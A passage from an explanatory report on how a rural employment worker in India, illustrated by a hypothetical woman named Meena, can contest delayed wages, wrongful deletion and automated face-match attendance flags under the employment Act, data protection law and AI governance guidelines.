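| 55 | The Coordinator rejects her appeal | Rs 35.10 |
| 56 | She appeals to the state authority | Rs 36.00 |
| 86 | The authority orders payment | Rs 63.00 |

The compensation works out at about 18 per cent a year, which is a decent rate of interest. But Rs 63 is about a fifth of a day's wage, and Meena could easily lose more than that by missing work for one trip to the district office, so many workers in her position would sensibly give up.

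She can also go to the district's ombudsperson, who can hold an enquiry and issue an award. An official who misses the seven-day limit breaches the Act and risks a penalty of up to Rs 10,000. If authorities imposed it even occasionally, it would give officials a much stronger reason to act on time than Rs 18 a day does.

Meena would lose far more if the council wrongly deleted her. A household that works 43 days a year, last year's average, earns Rs 12,900 at the minimum rate, and one that works all 125 days earns Rs 37,500. If her family still had its card but the state failed to provide work for those 43 days, the state would owe the family at least Rs 4,200 in unemployment allowance. Without a card, the family can't validly apply for work, so it would probably get neither the wages nor the allowance.

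A worker whom the app rejects at the site might also be denied unemployment allowance. The state's duty to pay the allowance ends once an official directs her to report for work. If she reports and her face doesn't match, an official might argue that the state has offered her a job and owes her nothing. She could reply that the state hasn't provided employment if she isn't allowed into the worksite. Her argument is probably the better one, but no known ruling addresses this point.

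The Ministry of Rural Development's *Related to Aadhaar authentication for the VB G RAM G* (2026), a legal notice from August, adds a new safeguard that may help when a biometric check against Aadhaar fails. Staff must offer another method where feasible, such as a fingerprint, an iris scan or a code sent to the person's phone. If those are impossible, the person may prove their identity with the signed QR code on their Aadhaar card or letter.

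This clearly covers e-KYC. Whether it covers the daily face match is less certain, because NMMS may compare Meena's face with a photograph stored by the scheme without consulting Aadhaar. A paper card would also be enough to confirm Meena's identity, but it would not show whether a photograph was taken on Monday.

### Whether anyone must tell her why

The Act does not require officials to tell Meena that software has flagged her. Schedule II gives every worker an opportunity to be heard, and the written answer to a complaint must include the conclusions of the enquiry. These rights help her only after she notices that the money is missing. An answer such as "Your attendance could not be verified" might satisfy the duty to state a conclusion without telling her which photograph caused the problem.

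She may have more protection outside the Act. Indian courts generally expect an authority to hear people and give reasons before it takes away something they are entitled to. Officials would therefore find it difficult to defend a deletion without notice. They could more easily defend a short hold on wages by saying they hadn't yet decided anything.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 adds only limited protection. It requires organisations to make reasonably sure that personal data are accurate and complete if they are likely to use the data to make a decision about someone. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, most such duties begin only in May 2027. The rights to see and correct one's data apply to data that a person has consented to share, but the state can often process data for benefits without fresh consent.

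The same law exempts much of the data processing done to prevent or detect offences, and the ministry could argue that fraud screening qualifies. The law also doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation of an automated decision. It has made it harder for unions to get information, because it widened the Right to Information Act's exemption for personal information. An office could cite this exemption to withhold the names of flagged workers, although it can still release them if the public interest is strong enough.

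The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, fit Meena's case much better. Their seven principles include putting people first, being accountable, and making systems understandable. The guidelines also recommend that organisations provide ways to complain. But they are voluntary, and Meena can't appeal to anyone if the rural development ministry ignores them.

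A proper notice to Meena would need to give only the date of the photograph, what looks wrong with it, the name of the official checking it and the day by which he must decide. A text message would be the cheapest way to send it, but many workers don't have their own phones. The village council could read the notices out at its weekly disclosure meeting, but this would tell the whole village that Meena was under suspicion, even though the flag is probably wrong. A paper slip from the mate would take longer but spare her that.
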